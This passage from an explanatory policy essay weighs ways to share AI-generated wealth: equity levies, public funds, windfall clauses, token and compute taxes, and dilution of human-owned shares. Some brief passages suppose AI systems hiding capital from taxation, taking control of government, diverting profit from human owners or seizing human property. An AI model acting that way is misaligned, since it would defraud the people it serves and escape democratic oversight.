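Reason also objects that the levy would depress the valuations behind the $7 trillion. Issuing shares doesn't by itself change what a company earns, but investors would probably pay less for a company whose largest shareholder is under instructions to put public goals ahead of profit. If they paid a third less, the yearly payment would fall to about $690. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would lose no purchase money,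 but families who had come to rely on the payment would receive less.

### The American discussion in December 2026

President Trump took up the idea within days of Sanders previewing the bill. On 5 June he said the government might take stakes in companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, 2026). He called this "a partnership with the American public" and said it would make people rich. Industry supporters of a public fund had in mind stakes of 1 to 5 per cent, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

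Trump also announced a meeting with the companies. The Washington Examiner reported in *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* that no meeting was scheduled at the time and that some of the companies hadn't heard about the idea. One of its sources suspected that a single conversation had been exaggerated. When TIME asked in October whether he would take a stake, Trump answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

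By late November, Trump was discussing a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia. He said he would have "loved" to take one but worried about legal problems such as insider trading, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. He also told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late", as quoted in Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, but he had not raised the idea with the company.

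No leading AI developer had agreed to give the government shares by early December. The administration holds stakes in 41 companies, including makers of steel, magnets and chips, but CBS News names no AI laboratory among them. On 3 December officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX to discuss the administration's AI accord. The commitments listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* concern safety audits and internal controls, not shares.

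The US also has no national fund to hold the shares. Trump ordered plans for one in February 2025, but only Congress can create it, according to Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, whom Leddy quotes in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Roll Call judged in June that Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won control of Congress for 2027, which makes a hearing more likely. A law still seems unlikely, since Trump could veto it and some Democrats are more interested in investigating the government's existing stakes than in adding to them.

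The companies are also less committed than the bill's preamble suggests. The preamble lists Anthropic among the supporters of an AI sovereign wealth fund, based on a collection of policy ideas for several possible futures. The collection includes sovereign wealth funds among the responses to faster change and possibly dramatic job losses, but Anthropic wrote that the proposals were not necessarily its own positions. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* later named sovereign wealth and equity-sharing as possible responses if AI causes unprecedented unemployment, and added that the company was less certain about the right answers in that case.

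### Lessons from Alaska, Norway and Russia

Alaska has the closest thing to the payment Sanders wants. It has saved oil revenue in its Permanent Fund since 1976 and paid dividends to residents since 1982. The fund now holds $91 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,000 in 2025 and $1,200 in 2026.

One worry about such payments is that people will stop working. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had followed similar trends before the dividend began. They found no fall in overall employment, though the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggested that people spent their dividends locally, which created jobs and offset any drop in work among those who chose to work less. The study is good evidence about payments of one or two thousand dollars, but we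 can learn little from it about payments large enough to live on. By the time payments are that large, many jobs may already have disappeared.

The dividend's history gives less reason to think it is safe from cuts. In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money set aside for it, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the dividend needs a new appropriation every year, like other state spending, and that the governor can veto that appropriation.

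The fund itself was intact throughout. Five per cent of it today would be about $6,100 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents, five times the 2026 dividend. Most of what the state draws from the fund now pays for government. Sanders's bill has the same weakness, because it too relies on a yearly appropriation and allows the money to go to other worthy causes. A legal formula that paid each person automatically would make the money harder to divert, because Congress would have to repeal the formula openly.

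**Norway** began its fund in 1990 and pays no individual dividend. The fund now holds more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). The government's rule is to spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year, which is its expected return after inflation. That comes to nearly $12,000 per person, which Norwegians receive as public services and lower taxes. This spending has continued through many changes of government.

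DeHaven argues that Norway and Alaska are poor precedents because each saved money from a resource it already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take a half share in private companies. This is a fair objection to the bill, although Norway collected much of its money through taxes. It takes 78 per cent of oil companies' profits, and they still drill. But the oil companies knew about the heavy taxes before they invested and could deduct their costs, while Anthropic's owners had no such warning when they bought their shares.

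**Russia** shows what can happen when citizens receive claims they can sell. From 1992 the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange it for shares in a state enterprise, put it into an investment fund or sell it for cash. Inflation was destroying savings and many people didn't know what the enterprises were worth, so many sold their vouchers, often for around $10 or less. Managers and outside investors accumulated them. Many of the funds collapsed, and some were frauds.

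The vouchers were only partly responsible for Russia's oligarchs. Some of the most notorious fortunes came from the loans-for-shares auctions of 1995, which didn't use vouchers. Shares in a listed AI company would also be much easier to value than shares in a newly privatized Russian factory were.

But people may sell even at a fair price. Suppose everyone receives a share that will be worth $1,000 in ten years and pays nothing before then. To someone with credit-card debt at 30 per cent interest, it is worth only $73 now. An investor who wants a return of 8 per cent a year would pay up to $463. Both gain if the debtor sells for $400. But the debtor will then have no claim on AI output in ten years, and if enough people in the same position sell, ownership will end up about as concentrated as it was before the shares were given out.

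A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would also make the debtor keep a share while paying 30 per cent interest. Altman's rule is a reasonable compromise, because it lets people do as they like with each year's payment but protects all the later ones. Collective ownership has a similar effect, since nobody can sell an individual piece of Alaska's fund. But the owner of an individual account has an asset in their own name, which a court would recognise and a governor can't take away with a veto.

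### Investment, borrowing and the alternative of a profit tax

Unlike a one-time, surprise tax on existing shares, Sanders's levy would change the return on future projects, because it also applies to later share issues. Suppose the fund already holds half of a company worth $1 billion, and the company wants to raise $100 million from new investors to build a data centre. If the data centre adds exactly what it cost, the company is worth $1.1 billion. The fund must still hold half, or $550 million, and the new investors need shares worth $100 million. That leaves the other owners with $450 million, down from $500 million. They break even only if the data centre adds $200 million, twice its cost.

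Projects that a company funds from its profits would avoid this problem, because the fund would bear half the cost in lost dividends. But young AI companies have small profits and raise enormous sums by selling shares. They also pay their staff partly in shares, which the bill counts as new issues. If Congress wants a 50 per cent stake, it would do less damage by taking it once and letting later share issues dilute the public's stake along with everyone else's.

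Start-ups would still expect to lose half of their shares on reaching $200 million in receipts. In the earlier example of ten start-ups that cost $100 million each, the one survivor had to be worth $1.1 billion to give investors a 10 per cent return. It would have to be worth $2.2 billion with the 50 per cent levy, but only $1.16 billion with a 5 per cent levy. Bearer-Friend and Polcz admit that forecasts about investment are speculative, but think that enthusiasm for AI shares is strong enough to survive the tax. Their view is plausible for a 5 per cent levy but doubtful for one of 50 per cent.

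Companies might also leave the United States. The bill would still tax a company that moved abroad if its management stayed in the country or most of its shareholders remained the same. This should stop companies from moving only their legal address, but it would probably do less to stop engineers from leaving to start new companies in Toronto or Singapore. Once the government has shares in a company, however, it keeps them even if the company moves, whereas it can lose revenue from a tax on domestic profits.

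The owners would go to court. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect them to argue that the levy is an unconstitutional taking of property. If the courts agreed, the government would owe them the market value of the shares, and the levy would become a purchase. Foreign shareholders would have a particular grievance, because their loss would benefit Americans. A country that had paid $15 billion for 1 per cent of Anthropic would be left with half of 1 per cent, and the dividends on the $7.5 billion stake it lost would go to Americans. Bostrom wants the United States to promise not to do this sort of thing.

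If the government bought the shares instead, nobody would have a grievance, but the United States runs a deficit and would have to borrow the money. Zuckerman notes that economists on the left and right have warned against borrowing to buy shares. If the government borrowed $1 trillion at 4.5 per cent and the shares returned 7 per cent, the profit would be $25 billion a year, or $74 a person. A bad year for AI shares could erase a decade of that profit. Donated shares would require no borrowing at first, but a government in deficit that paid out the dividends would still be borrowing in effect, because it could have used the money to reduce its debt.

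Holding only AI shares is risky. Norway's fund owns small pieces of thousands of foreign companies so that Norwegians don't depend on oil for everything. But many American workers stand to lose if AI does well, and AI shares would then compensate them. This is a reason to own shares across the AI industry, but not to bet on two or three laboratories. Growiec and colleagues conclude that universal basic capital, or a basic income funded by capital taxes, is the policy most likely to bring a lasting reduction in inequality, but the capital that matters most in their model is chips and robots. On this view, one of the better features of Sanders's bill is its broad definition of an AI company, which critics complain stretches to Nvidia and Tesla.

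The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* makes a different complaint, that Americans would own "a profitable, but toxic, asset" and come to depend on companies that displace jobs and burn fossil fuel. Norwegians are in the same position with oil and seem to accept it.

The government already has a stake in every profitable company through the corporate income tax. If a company earns $100 in profit, the federal government takes $21. Under Sanders's bill the fund would own half of the remaining $79, so the public's total share would be 60.5 per cent. A profit tax of 60.5 per cent would give the public the same share of profits without giving it any shares, and the government would receive the money in cash whether or not the company paid a dividend.

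A tax on profits raises nothing until there are profits. Even if all of Anthropic's adjusted operating income for the first half of 2026 had been taxable, a 21 per cent tax would have raised about $340 million. A 5 per cent stake in the company was worth $87.5 billion in November, but the government could spend that money only by selling the shares, and it would then rely on taxes again.

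## Taxes and profit-sharing pledges as claims without ownership

The public can receive part of what AI companies earn without owning any of them. A company can pledge some of its future profits, or a government can tax the company's profits, products or machines. Under these arrangements, the existing owners keep their shares and votes, so the public depends entirely on someone's ability to make the company pay.

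### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a contract in which an AI company agrees in advance to give away a rising share of its profits if they ever become enormous. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) works out the idea in detail and argues that companies might sign because the promise costs little while huge profits are unlikely, and because it could win over staff, customers and governments in the meantime.

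Their illustrative schedule measures a company's annual pre-tax profit against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so the thresholds rise as the economy grows. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent above that. An earlier, shorter paper, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), defines a windfall as profit that a company could not earn without a transformative breakthrough in AI. The numerical threshold is easier to enforce because nobody has to prove where the profit came from.

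World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year. Suppose a company earns $2.4 trillion, or 2 per cent of it.

| Part of the profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Next $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| Last $1,200 billion | 20% | $240 billion |
| **All $2,400 billion** | **10.5% on average** | **$250.8 billion** |

This comes to about $31 for each person on Earth. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that equal cash payments would be the best use of the money, because programmes such as malaria prevention seem to do more good per dollar. They also say the clause is meant for an unlikely future, and they found no company in history whose profits had reached 1 per cent of world output. Anthropic's adjusted operating income would have to be about 37 times its rate in the first half of 2026 before the company owed anything.

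The company would sign the contract with a **distributor**, an organisation that receives the money and spends it for the public. American directors must act in their company's interest, so shareholders might object to such a large gift. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company makes it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought in $5.3 billion but were reasonable pay at the time for the head of a small company. In their example, a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 has an expected cost of about $650 million in today's money, compared with the $447 million that the most generous corporate donor gave away in 2015.

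This defence gets weaker as AI companies become more valuable. If a company has a one in five chance of owing $250 billion a year from 2036, the expected cost at the same 10 per cent discount rate is more than $200 billion. Shareholders would have much better grounds for calling that unreasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign as the windfall became more likely. Their legal analysis mostly covers Delaware law. A later series of posts, *Towards a Worldwide, Wateright Windfall Clause*, began to look at other common-law countries, but its author shelved the project in 2023.

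### Enforcement and racing

A company that owed $250 billion would try hard to avoid paying. It could book the profit in a subsidiary, but the contract can include the profits of every subsidiary. It could sell its AI systems to a company that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit, so the shareholders would gain only if the buyer overpaid.

A company that simply refuses to pay is much harder to deal with. By the time the clause mattered, the company would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world and might be able to bribe or intimidate judges and lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts that enforce judgments reliably, making the company pay the distributor's legal costs, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. The last measure relies on the company to strengthen its opponent's case. O'Keefe and colleagues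 concede that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

The clause could also distort competition between AI developers. Investors may prefer a company that has promised nothing, which would leave more public-spirited developers short of money and less likely to win. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in non-voting shares and giving new investors a prior claim on the profits. The early owners would then bear most of the cost, and the company could still raise money on good terms.

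They also argue that the clause would hardly discourage innovation, and their schedule supports this. A company with profits of 5 per cent of world output, or $6 trillion, would pay about 16 per cent and keep $5 trillion. But the clause would also do very little to slow a race, since hardly anyone who would cut corners for $6 trillion would refuse to do so for $5 trillion.

No leading AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI once had a similar rule, which capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and sent the excess to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the non-profit received about 26 per cent of the company's shares instead. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but this covers their own wealth, not the company's profits. A voluntary promise is most useful where no government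 can or will act, especially for people in countries that cannot tax the company, but elsewhere it is a poor substitute for a tax.

### Taxes when few people earn wages

Korinek and Lockwood describe how taxation would have to change in two stages. In stage 1, machines do most of the work, but people still consume most of the output. In stage 2, AI systems also use a growing share of output for their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood include windfall clauses and public funds among the ways to prepare.

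Taxes on pay raise less in stage 1 because there is less pay to tax. Let α be capital's share of income, so that workers receive 1 − α, and let ε measure how strongly people cut their hours when their after-tax pay falls. In the model, which holds the amount of capital fixed, the most that a labour tax can raise as a fraction of output is

(1 − α) / [1 + ε(1 − α)]

If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60 per cent of income, the limit is 46 per cent of output. If workers receive 10 per cent, it is 9.5 per cent. The United States collects about 25 per cent of its output in taxes, and a labour tax could not raise that much once workers' share fell below about 29 per cent, even at a rate close to 90 per cent. (Revenue in dollars might still grow if AI made the economy much larger.)

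Korinek and Lockwood therefore expect taxes on consumption to take over. A constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. At a rate of 25 per cent, $125 buys goods worth $100, so a person loses a fifth of their spending power whether the money came from a salary or an inheritance. The tax does not change the return on saving. Someone who invests the $125 for a year at 8 per cent has $135, which buys goods worth $108, or 8 per cent more than they could have bought a year earlier.

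The United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5 per cent to replace all its present taxes. In the model without labour, a government could approach complete equality by continuing to raise the rate and sharing out the revenue. In reality, people would evade a very high tax or make more things at home. If the government can't raise the rate far enough, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on the normal return to capital, because the reduction in inequality is worth some loss of investment.

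A consumption tax collects very little from owners who reinvest nearly everything, and nothing from an AI system that spends its income on more computers. Stage 2 begins when such owners and AI systems make up much of the economy.

### Harvesting AI capital

Korinek and Lockwood compare taxation in stage 2 to harvesting a growing tree. If people cut too much now, they will have less to cut later. The AI entity in the model owns all the capital, worth K_t in year t. By the end of the year it has AK_t, which includes the original capital as well as everything the capital produced. The entity uses up a fraction 1 − γ of this on its own goals. The state takes a fraction τ of the remainder, and people consume the revenue:

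c_t = τγAK_t

The entity reinvests what is left:

K_{t+1} = (1 − τ)γAK_t

People value each year's consumption by its logarithm, so a 10 per cent rise is worth the same to them however rich they are. They also give each year β times the weight of the year before. If they discount the future by 4 per cent a year, β is 0.96. When we add up the value of all future years, the part that depends on the tax rate is

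ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²

The first term is the benefit of taking a larger fraction every year. The second is the cost of slower growth, which accumulates because each year's tax reduces the capital in all later years. At the best rate, a slightly higher tax would add as much to the benefit as to the cost:

1/τ = β / [(1 − β)(1 − τ)]

This simplifies to τ = 1 − β, or 4 per cent. The best tax rate equals the human discount rate, regardless of how productive the AI entity is or how much it spends on itself.

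Suppose the entity starts with $100 trillion and ends the year with $120 trillion after its own spending. A 4 per cent tax takes $4.8 trillion, or $600 for each of eight billion people. Because the tax falls on the whole stock of capital, it takes 24 per cent of that year's $20 trillion gain. The remaining capital is still 15 per cent larger than a year earlier, and next year's payment is 15 per cent higher too. A 50 per cent tax would pay each person $7,500 in the first year, but capital and payments would then shrink by 40 per cent a year. By the fifth year, the annual payment would be larger under the 4 per cent tax.

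The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The state can still collect.** The AI entity pays whatever the law requires, and never hides its capital or takes control of the government. Whether real AI systems would submit to taxation is a separate question.
- **The AI entity owns everything.** People have no capital of their own, and nothing that the entity buys for itself benefits them or can be taxed.
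- **Taxes don't change how much it saves.** The entity reinvests the same fraction of what it has left after tax, at any rate.
- **People's preferences are logarithmic.** If extra consumption loses its value faster than this as people get richer, they should take more now. Korinek and Lockwood calculate a rate of about 11 per cent for one such case, with the same 20 per cent growth as in the example above.
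- **Capital never runs into diminishing returns.** Twice as much of it always produces twice as much, with no shortage of land or energy.

Changing the later assumptions would mostly change the best rate. If the state can't collect, there is no revenue at any rate.

The AI entity could also stand for a few human owners who already consume all they want, or for a system that a non-profit runs for humanity. The non-profit would have the system spend nothing on its own goals and pass 4 per cent of its resources to people every year, so no tax would be needed.

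### Token, compute and robot taxes

Most AI taxes that politicians discuss fall on something visible, such as chips, robots or tokens. Korinek and Lockwood judge such a tax by asking whether it falls on a stock of equipment or a flow of services, whether the buyer is a household or a business, and whether the income is rent or a normal return.

| Tax | What it falls on | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
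| Tokens or robot services sold to households | A flow of services for final use | Stage 1, as part of a consumption tax |
| Tokens sold to businesses | A flow of services for producing other things | Not in stage 1, because it distorts production |
| Ownership of chips or robots | A stock of capital, mostly earning a normal return | Mainly stage 2 |
| A chipmaker's monopoly profit | Rent | Either stage, if the government can identify it |

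A token tax should distinguish between households and businesses, because taxing businesses can push them towards more expensive methods. Suppose a dental practice pays $1,000 a month for an AI system that handles its bookings, and the next cheapest method costs $1,050. A 10 per cent token tax raises the cost of the AI system to $1,100, so the practice switches. It now wastes $50 a month, and the government collects nothing. A value-added tax avoids this by letting businesses reclaim the tax on what they buy, so that only households pay.

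Some supporters of robot taxes would welcome them if they led firms to employ a person, such as a receptionist, instead of a machine. Korinek and Lockwood take this argument seriously, since a tax on machines that replace workers can encourage inventors to make tools that help workers instead. But the argument no longer holds once AI can do nearly every job better and more cheaply, because little human work is left to protect.

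Politicians and executives have proposed several taxes on the use of AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reports that the investor Mark Cuban has proposed a federal charge per token, Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo a 10 per cent surcharge, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic a 3 per cent levy on revenue. Anthropic's revenue is running at about $80 billion a year, so Amodei's levy would collect roughly $2.4 billion a year from the company, or $7 for each American.

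Dave Friedman, a critic of Cuban's plan, points out that AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, and could lower the count without changing the service. With prices falling about 13-fold a year, a fixed charge equal to 10 per cent of today's price would be 130 per cent of the price a year from now. A tax set as a percentage of the price, as Weinberg suggests, solves both problems. Friedman also objects that a tax on American providers would send customers to foreign ones.

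The 2026 paper *Token Taxes* answers that objection by placing the tax at the point of sale. A customer in Manchester would pay the British tax whether the model ran in Oregon or Shanghai, so countries without AI companies could also collect such a tax. To catch companies that under-report, the paper proposes audits in stages. Auditors would first check token counts from outside the system, then apply tax rates based on norms, and finally inspect the system itself. The paper also considers a tax on FLOPs, the calculations that chips perform. *Token Taxes* calls for simulations of a token tax's economic effects and raises the question of how to stop the countries that lead in AI from vetoing one.

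Enforcement would be easiest for a few large companies that sell access over the internet, and much harder for open models, which people can run on their own computers without buying tokens.

### Paying citizens now or building a public stake

Wossnig's study is the kind of simulation that *Token Taxes* calls for, although it tests a levy on AI revenue rather than a charge per token. It simulates 2,000 people, a business sector, a government and foreign investors over 600 periods, with a recipient for every payment. Robots gradually take over routine work and AI takes over skilled office work. A foreign company owns the AI and charges a licence fee of a quarter of the value produced in the office-work sector, or about 13 per cent of national output. Wossnig has Britain in mind as the paying country.

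| Policy | Tax revenue from capital, % of output | Government's net worth, relative to output | Gini coefficient of wealth | Foreign-owned share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0 | 0.9 | 0.544 | 69% |
| 15% tax on robot income | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.540 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue, kept by the state | 3.7 | 2.8 | 0.535 | 51% |
| 30% tax on the licence fee, paid out to citizens | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.506 | 40% |

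Corporate tax collects almost nothing because British businesses deduct the licence fee as a cost. The robot tax raises some money but doesn't tax the fee either. With no tax on the fee, the foreign company invests it in British assets and ends up owning more than two thirds of the country's capital.

The last two policies raise similar amounts. When the state keeps the money, its net worth triples and it has assets that could pay citizens later. When it pays the money out, wealth is somewhat more equal but the state saves nothing extra. The household in the opening example would probably prefer the cash if both adults had just lost their jobs, and the public stake if they were still working.

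The two taxes also differ in their rates and in what they fall on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of saving the revenue rather than spending it. Foreign ownership probably falls further when citizens get the cash because the 30 per cent tax falls directly on the fee that the company would have invested. A better experiment would keep the tax the same and change only what the government did with the revenue.

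Foreign ownership also depends on what the company does with its fees. If it spends them all on British goods instead of British assets, its share of the capital falls to zero, but Britain invests less and output is about 30 per cent lower. The size of the licence fee is also an assumption. Wossnig notes that the leading AI companies were still losing money, so the model's large, lasting profits are what investors hope for.

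In the simulation, if the AI company reacts to the tax by offering less to British customers, output falls to about 78 per cent of its untaxed level. Revenue still rises with the tax rate up to 40 per cent, the highest rate tested. This is evidence against the claim that such a tax would defeat itself, but it is fairly weak because Wossnig capped the damage the tax could do in each period.

In another experiment, Wossnig taxes all the profits of foreign owners in the country where they earn them. A tax on dividends alone would collect almost nothing while the owners were reinvesting, so the state takes its part of the reinvested profit in shares. The tax then works much like the share levies proposed by Bearer-Friend and Polcz or Senator Sanders, but it applies only to new profits.

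The results differ for a country that owns its AI companies, as the United States does. The fee stays in the country, but it goes mostly to people who already own capital, and the Gini coefficient of wealth rises to about 0.60. A 5 per cent wealth tax brings the coefficient back to roughly the level in the British case. Britain can't use a wealth tax this way because the owners live elsewhere.

### Universal basic compute

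A government could also give people computing power, as Huang and Manning suggest. This is usually called universal basic compute. In 2024 Sam Altman described a version in which everyone would receive a slice of the computing power behind a future AI model. The survey by Growiec and colleagues includes a related idea, state-issued permits for computing power and robots.

People could use their allotment to run an AI tutor or a small business without asking a company for credit. Most would probably rent it out for a cash income that rose and fell with the price of computing. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, one chip per person brings in about $17,500 a year, before electricity costs. But one chip for every American would mean 340 million chips, and Broadcom would need more than a century to supply them at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The rent would also collapse if that many chips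 came onto the market.

The value of the allotment would depend on how the law defined it. A right to a million tokens a day would let people do the same work every year, but its resale value would shrink as prices fell. A right to a fixed fraction of all computing power would give people more as the industry grew. Someone would also have to replace the hardware, which Wossnig assumes loses 18 per cent of its value a year. If the law makes AI companies supply the computing power for free, universal basic compute is a tax paid in kind, and it discourages them from building data centres much as a cash tax would.

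### A 20 per cent tax and a 20 per cent share

Suppose a company makes $100 billion a year in profit. One country taxes the profit at 20 per cent. Another has no profit tax, but its public fund received 20 per cent of the company's shares for free, without voting rights.

| What happens | The tax pays | The share pays |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays out all its profit as dividends | $20 billion | $20 billion |
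| It reinvests all its profit | $20 billion | Nothing yet, but the stake may gain about $20 billion in value |
| It loses $100 billion | Nothing | Nothing, and the stake loses value |
| It sells new shares equal to a quarter of the old ones, then pays out $100 billion | $20 billion | $16 billion |
| It moves half its profit to a country that the tax doesn't reach, then pays out everything | $10 billion | $20 billion |
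| A new government halves the tax rate, and the company pays out everything | $10 billion | $20 billion |

The tax and the share pay the same only if the company distributes its profits, issues no new shares and keeps its profits where the government can tax them. New shares needn't make the fund poorer, though, if the company sells them at full price. The tax is better for people who need money while the company is still growing. The share is better if the company is likely to move its profits abroad or if the public fears a future tax cut, but a future government could also sell the fund's shares.

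A cash-flow tax would behave more like the share, because the government would collect nothing while the company reinvested all its profit and would collect more later if the investments succeeded. A government that can't predict what the company will do could combine a 10 per cent profit tax with a 10 per cent share. It would receive $19 billion if the company paid out all its after-tax profit and $10 billion if the company reinvested it.

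## Whether human-owned shares keep their value as the AI economy grows

A public fund that owned 20 per cent of every company today could own almost none of the economy in fifty years, even if nobody took any of its shares. This would happen if most of the growth came from companies that don't exist yet. To see how serious the problem is, suppose the world stays at peace, courts enforce property rights, and people start out owning everything. AI systems then take over nearly all the work, including managing companies and founding new ones.

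Pessimists compare people who own shares in an AI economy to Europe's landed aristocrats, who entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power. Within 200 years the aristocrats were a minor force in most industrial countries. Pessimists think human shareholders could lose ground in the same way because the valuable kinds of capital change, nobody can buy a share of everything, managers know more than owners, some profits go to AI agents, and fast growth dilutes old fortunes.

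### How owners could lose ground

Before industrialisation, capital mostly meant farmland, and its yield was fairly predictable. Factories and railways were riskier but earned more, and an industrialist could use the profits from one factory to build another. People who now own houses, shops and ordinary companies may fall behind, as landowners did, if the most profitable assets turn out to be computing power, AI systems or something nobody has invented yet.

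Human shareholders could try to own a little of everything. An index fund, which holds shares in every company on a list, does this fairly well for large listed companies. But start-ups aren't on the list, and a company that funds its growth from its own profits may never need to sell shares to outsiders.

Shareholders also know less about a company than its managers do. Someone whose pension fund holds 3,000 companies can't check whether one of them is overpaying a supplier. If AIs managed both the company and the supplier, they could sign thousands of contracts a day, and an overpriced one would be even harder to spot.

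Human owners can lose some of the profits to AI agents even if no one is dishonest. Suppose people own all the computing power and rent it to three AI agents that trade on their own account. The agents would pay up to $100, $160 and $200 an hour. If the owners have to set one price, they earn the most at $160, when two agents rent and pay $320 in total. The agent that would have paid $200 keeps $40, which it can invest. To leave the agents with nothing, the owners would have to know the most each would pay and charge it that amount, for a total of $460. Feudal landlords came close to this because they knew how much a field would yield, but they knew much less about what a site was worth to a factory owner.

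### How fast the human share would shrink

Suppose 1 per cent of human wealth leaks to AI agents in every round of investment, and the agents then earn the same return on it as people do. After n rounds, the human share of all wealth is

(0.99)^n

This reaches one half after about 69 rounds, which is 345 years if a round takes five years and 17 years if it takes three months.

But if the economy grows by 10 per cent a round, human wealth still grows by 1.10 × 0.99 − 1, or about 8.9 per cent. After 69 rounds the economy is 718 times as large as at the start. People own half of it, so they are about 360 times as rich. The result depends heavily on the size of the leak:

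| Leak per round | Human share after 69 rounds | Human wealth after 69 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 360 times the starting level |
| 5% | 2.9% | 21 times the starting level |
| 10% | 0.07% | Half the starting level |

If the economy grows by 10 per cent a year, people get poorer only if their share of it shrinks by more than about 9.1 per cent a year. So their share could shrink rapidly and they could still live better every year. Pessimists mostly accept this. They expect people to lose their economic power, but think it quite possible that nearly everyone would be very comfortable by today's standards.

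The calculation also assumes a larger loss than it needs to, because it applies the leak to everything people own. An owner who misses out on a start-up or rents out a chip too cheaply loses only some new profit. If AI agents captured half of the growth on human capital, human wealth would still grow by 5 per cent a round, though the human share would halve in about 15 rounds. If they captured 1 per cent of the growth, the share would take more than 760 rounds to halve.

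All of this assumes that AI agents can own what leaks to them. Present law doesn't recognise AI systems as owners. When an AI manager lets profit leak, the money goes to another person or to a company, and people own the companies. Under this rule people as a group would keep 100 per cent of the wealth however much leaked, although a lucky few might end up with most of it. The rule could be hard to enforce. For example, an AI system running a foundation with no shareholders could build up a fortune that belonged to people only on paper.

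Some writers would deliberately let AI systems own property. *Give AIs a stake in the future* argues that human shares will mean something only if our laws and property rights survive, and that AI systems are most likely to support these if they benefit from them. A podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), considers a world around 2100 in which AI systems do basically all the work and people live off land and companies they own. Letting AI systems own property could be a good trade if it keeps them from seizing human property outright, but people can't count on keeping the same share of the economy, because AI systems could gradually acquire more of it.

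### Dilution in the stock market

Ordinary shareholders have long owned a shrinking part of the stock market, because existing companies sell new shares and new companies join the market. For every American share in 1926 there were about 5.5 by late 2001, according to Bernstein and Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*. This amounts to dilution of 2.3 per cent a year.

From 1900 to 2000, American dividends per share grew by 0.6 per cent a year after inflation, while the economy grew by 3.3 per cent. Over the century, dividends per share rose by about 80 per cent, while output per person rose about sevenfold and the economy grew 26-fold. If a public fund had held American shares and paid out every dividend, its payments would have fallen far behind ordinary incomes.

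Investors who reinvested their dividends did much better. Their real return in the United States was 6.7 per cent a year, twice the growth rate of the economy. Across the 16 countries that Bernstein and Arnott compare, total returns beat economic growth in all but Japan and Italy. At the American rates, an owner could have spent about 3 per cent of their wealth a year, the rate set by Norway's rule, and kept pace with the economy, before taxes and fees. A fund that spent 5 per cent a year, the most Senator Sanders's bill allows, would have halved in size relative to the economy about every 37 years.

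Dividends also understate what shareholders received, because companies return money by buying back their own shares. *The Long-Run Drivers of Stock Returns* (Straehl and Ibbotson, 2017) counts both dividends and buybacks from 1871 to 2014, and finds that payouts per share grew in line with productivity while total payouts grew in line with GDP. This is more reassuring about shareholders' living standards than about their share of the economy. If companies added billions of AI workers, total output could grow much faster than output per worker, and that difference would matter far more than it did in the past.

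AI might cause worse dilution. In the nine countries that suffered serious war damage in the twentieth century, dividends per share grew 4.1 percentage points a year more slowly than the economy, compared with 2.3 points in the other seven. Bernstein and Arnott think rapid technological change could have a similar effect to war, because obsolescence also destroys the value of old equipment, and companies must raise new capital to replace it. AI chips already become obsolete very quickly.

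An index fund spreads the risk but doesn't stop the dilution. Suppose all listed companies are worth $100 billion and a fund owns 1 per cent of each. New companies worth $5 billion then join the market. To hold an equal fraction of every company, the fund must sell nearly 5 per cent of its old shares to buy shares in the new companies. It then owns 0.95 per cent of each. If this happens every year, its fraction halves in about 14 years. In *Drifting apart*, Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015) describe the same process and point out that the gains from founding new companies go to a small part of the population.

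Investors seem to demand a higher return from shares partly because new companies may ruin the ones they own. Gârleanu and colleagues estimate that this risk accounts for about a third of the extra return that shares earned over safe assets from 1966 to 2012. A later paper, *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2024), connects the disruption of old companies by young ones with turnover among the wealthy.

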